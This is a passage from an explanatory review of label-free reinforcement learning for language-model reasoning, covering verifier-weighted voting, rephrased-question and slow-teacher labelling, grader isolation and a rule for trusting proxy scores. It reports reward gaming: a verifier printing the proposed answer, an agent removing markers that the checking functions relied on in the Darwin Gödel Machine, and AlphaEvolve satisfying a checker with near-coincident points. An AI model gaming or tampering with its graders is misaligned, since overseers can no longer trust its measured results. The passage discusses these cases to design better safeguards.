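Suppose 30 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and ten give the right one. The programs confirm two of the 30 and eight of the ten, and each confirmed solution counts as five votes. The wrong answer then gets 28 + 2 × 5 = 38 votes and the right one gets 2 + 8 × 5 = 42, so training rewards the right answer, which would have lost an ordinary vote.

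The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, though often by less than the variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. At 64 solutions per question, the checks increased the number of tokens by 61%. With 16 solutions, the method reached 20.0% accuracy and used 60% fewer tokens than majority voting with 64.

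The paper attributes the gain to verification itself, because the gain persisted when the model being trained also wrote the checks. That holds for two of the three models tested. For the third, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, checking its own work raised accuracy only to 16.7%, so most of its gain depended on having a separate model do the checking.

The checks were also right only about 73% of the time with the usual verifier, and giving confirmed solutions extra weight worked better than counting only those solutions. Training with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier gave worse results than training with plain voting. This verifier sometimes wrote a program that just printed the proposed answer, so the check confirmed the answer whether or not it was correct.

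A more exact check helped much more on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while a verifier that translated proposed solutions into constraints for a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. Both results are promising, but they don't show whether tool checks would prevent the collapses seen in long runs on larger sets. The mathematics runs used at most 500 training questions, and majority voting is relatively stable on sets of that size.

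### Asking the question another way

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check on a model's answers without using a tool. In one version of the method, a 32-billion-parameter model rephrases each question. The model in training answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. This should discourage answers that depend on an accident of wording, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes on both wordings. It also gives full reward to a model that answers 0 to every question.

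A second version takes the labels from a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher. After each step, the teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards those of the model in training. This fraction shrinks from 1% to 0.01%, so the teacher needs about 69 steps to cover half the distance to a new position at first, and nearly 7,000 by the end. The model therefore can't quickly change its own labels.

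The following results are for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 50.0% |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4% | 51.2% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 54.4% |
| Rephrasing and slow teacher | 81.6% | 53.8% |
| Gold labels | 86.6% | 61.8% |

Rephrasing kept training stable on the easier MATH problems, but training still collapsed on DAPO. The slow teacher kept it stable on both. Keeping the teacher fixed lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0%. A slow teacher may therefore be a good compromise between fixed labels, which are safer but don't improve, and labels from the current model, which improve at first but can collapse. It takes more computation, because the teacher must also generate several solutions to every question.

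Part of the apparent benefit of rephrasing came from having more questions. On school arithmetic, after training on MATH problems, accuracy was 89.8% with ordinary voting, 93.5% with ordinary voting on both wordings, and 93.7% when each wording's label came from the other.

Zhang and colleagues also report a score of 94.0% on school arithmetic with the slow teacher, compared with 87.2% with gold labels. This difference is weak evidence that self-made labels teach better reasoning. The untrained model scored only 27.8% on this test but 72.4% on the much harder MATH-500, so much of the gain probably came from following the expected answer format.

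### Moving the grader out of reach

None of these methods helps if the optimiser can alter the result. Hiding the checking functions wasn't enough in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent could still remove the markers they relied on. The tests, the logs, the timer and everything else the grader reads have to come from outside the agent's control.

One way to do this is to let the agent submit only its finished code. A separate machine copies the code into a clean environment, runs it without network access, and returns a score. The grader should read outputs without loading them into its own process, to prevent the kind of tampering described earlier. This set-up takes more engineering, and the agent loses error messages it could have used to make legitimate fixes.

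Isolation protects the grader but doesn't improve its criteria. AlphaEvolve satisfied its geometry checker without modifying it, by placing points almost on top of one another. People still need to read some of the highest-scoring submissions.

### When to use the score, cap it or wait

Suppose a good change gains g a week and a bad one loses l a week, and a fraction p of the top scorers are good. Adopting a change before the slow check finishes pays on average only if

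p > l / (g + l)

The length of the slow check doesn't affect this threshold, but a longer check means more weeks of gains or losses. With 25 passes in 50 checks, p probably lies between 36% and 64%. If a bad change does half as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is 33% and the loop can use the score. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75% and the loop should wait. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%, and 50 checks aren't enough to tell which side of it p is on.

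This assumes that people can run the slow check on a copy and reverse a bad change. A trader can't observe live results without trading, but can start with a small stake. For most other loops, a reasonable rule is:

1. Wait if a bad change could do lasting damage before the slow check finishes. The score can still help to choose which candidates to check.
2. Otherwise, slow-check about 50 top scorers from a search of the planned size. Use the score if the whole likely range for p is above the threshold and the grader is out of the optimiser's reach. Repeat the check as the loop runs.
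3. If only smaller searches pass, cap the search at the largest size that did, and count every candidate scored since the last slow check.
4. If no search size passes, wait. Collect more slow checks if the threshold lies within the likely range, and stop using the score even for shortlists if top scorers do no better than random candidates.
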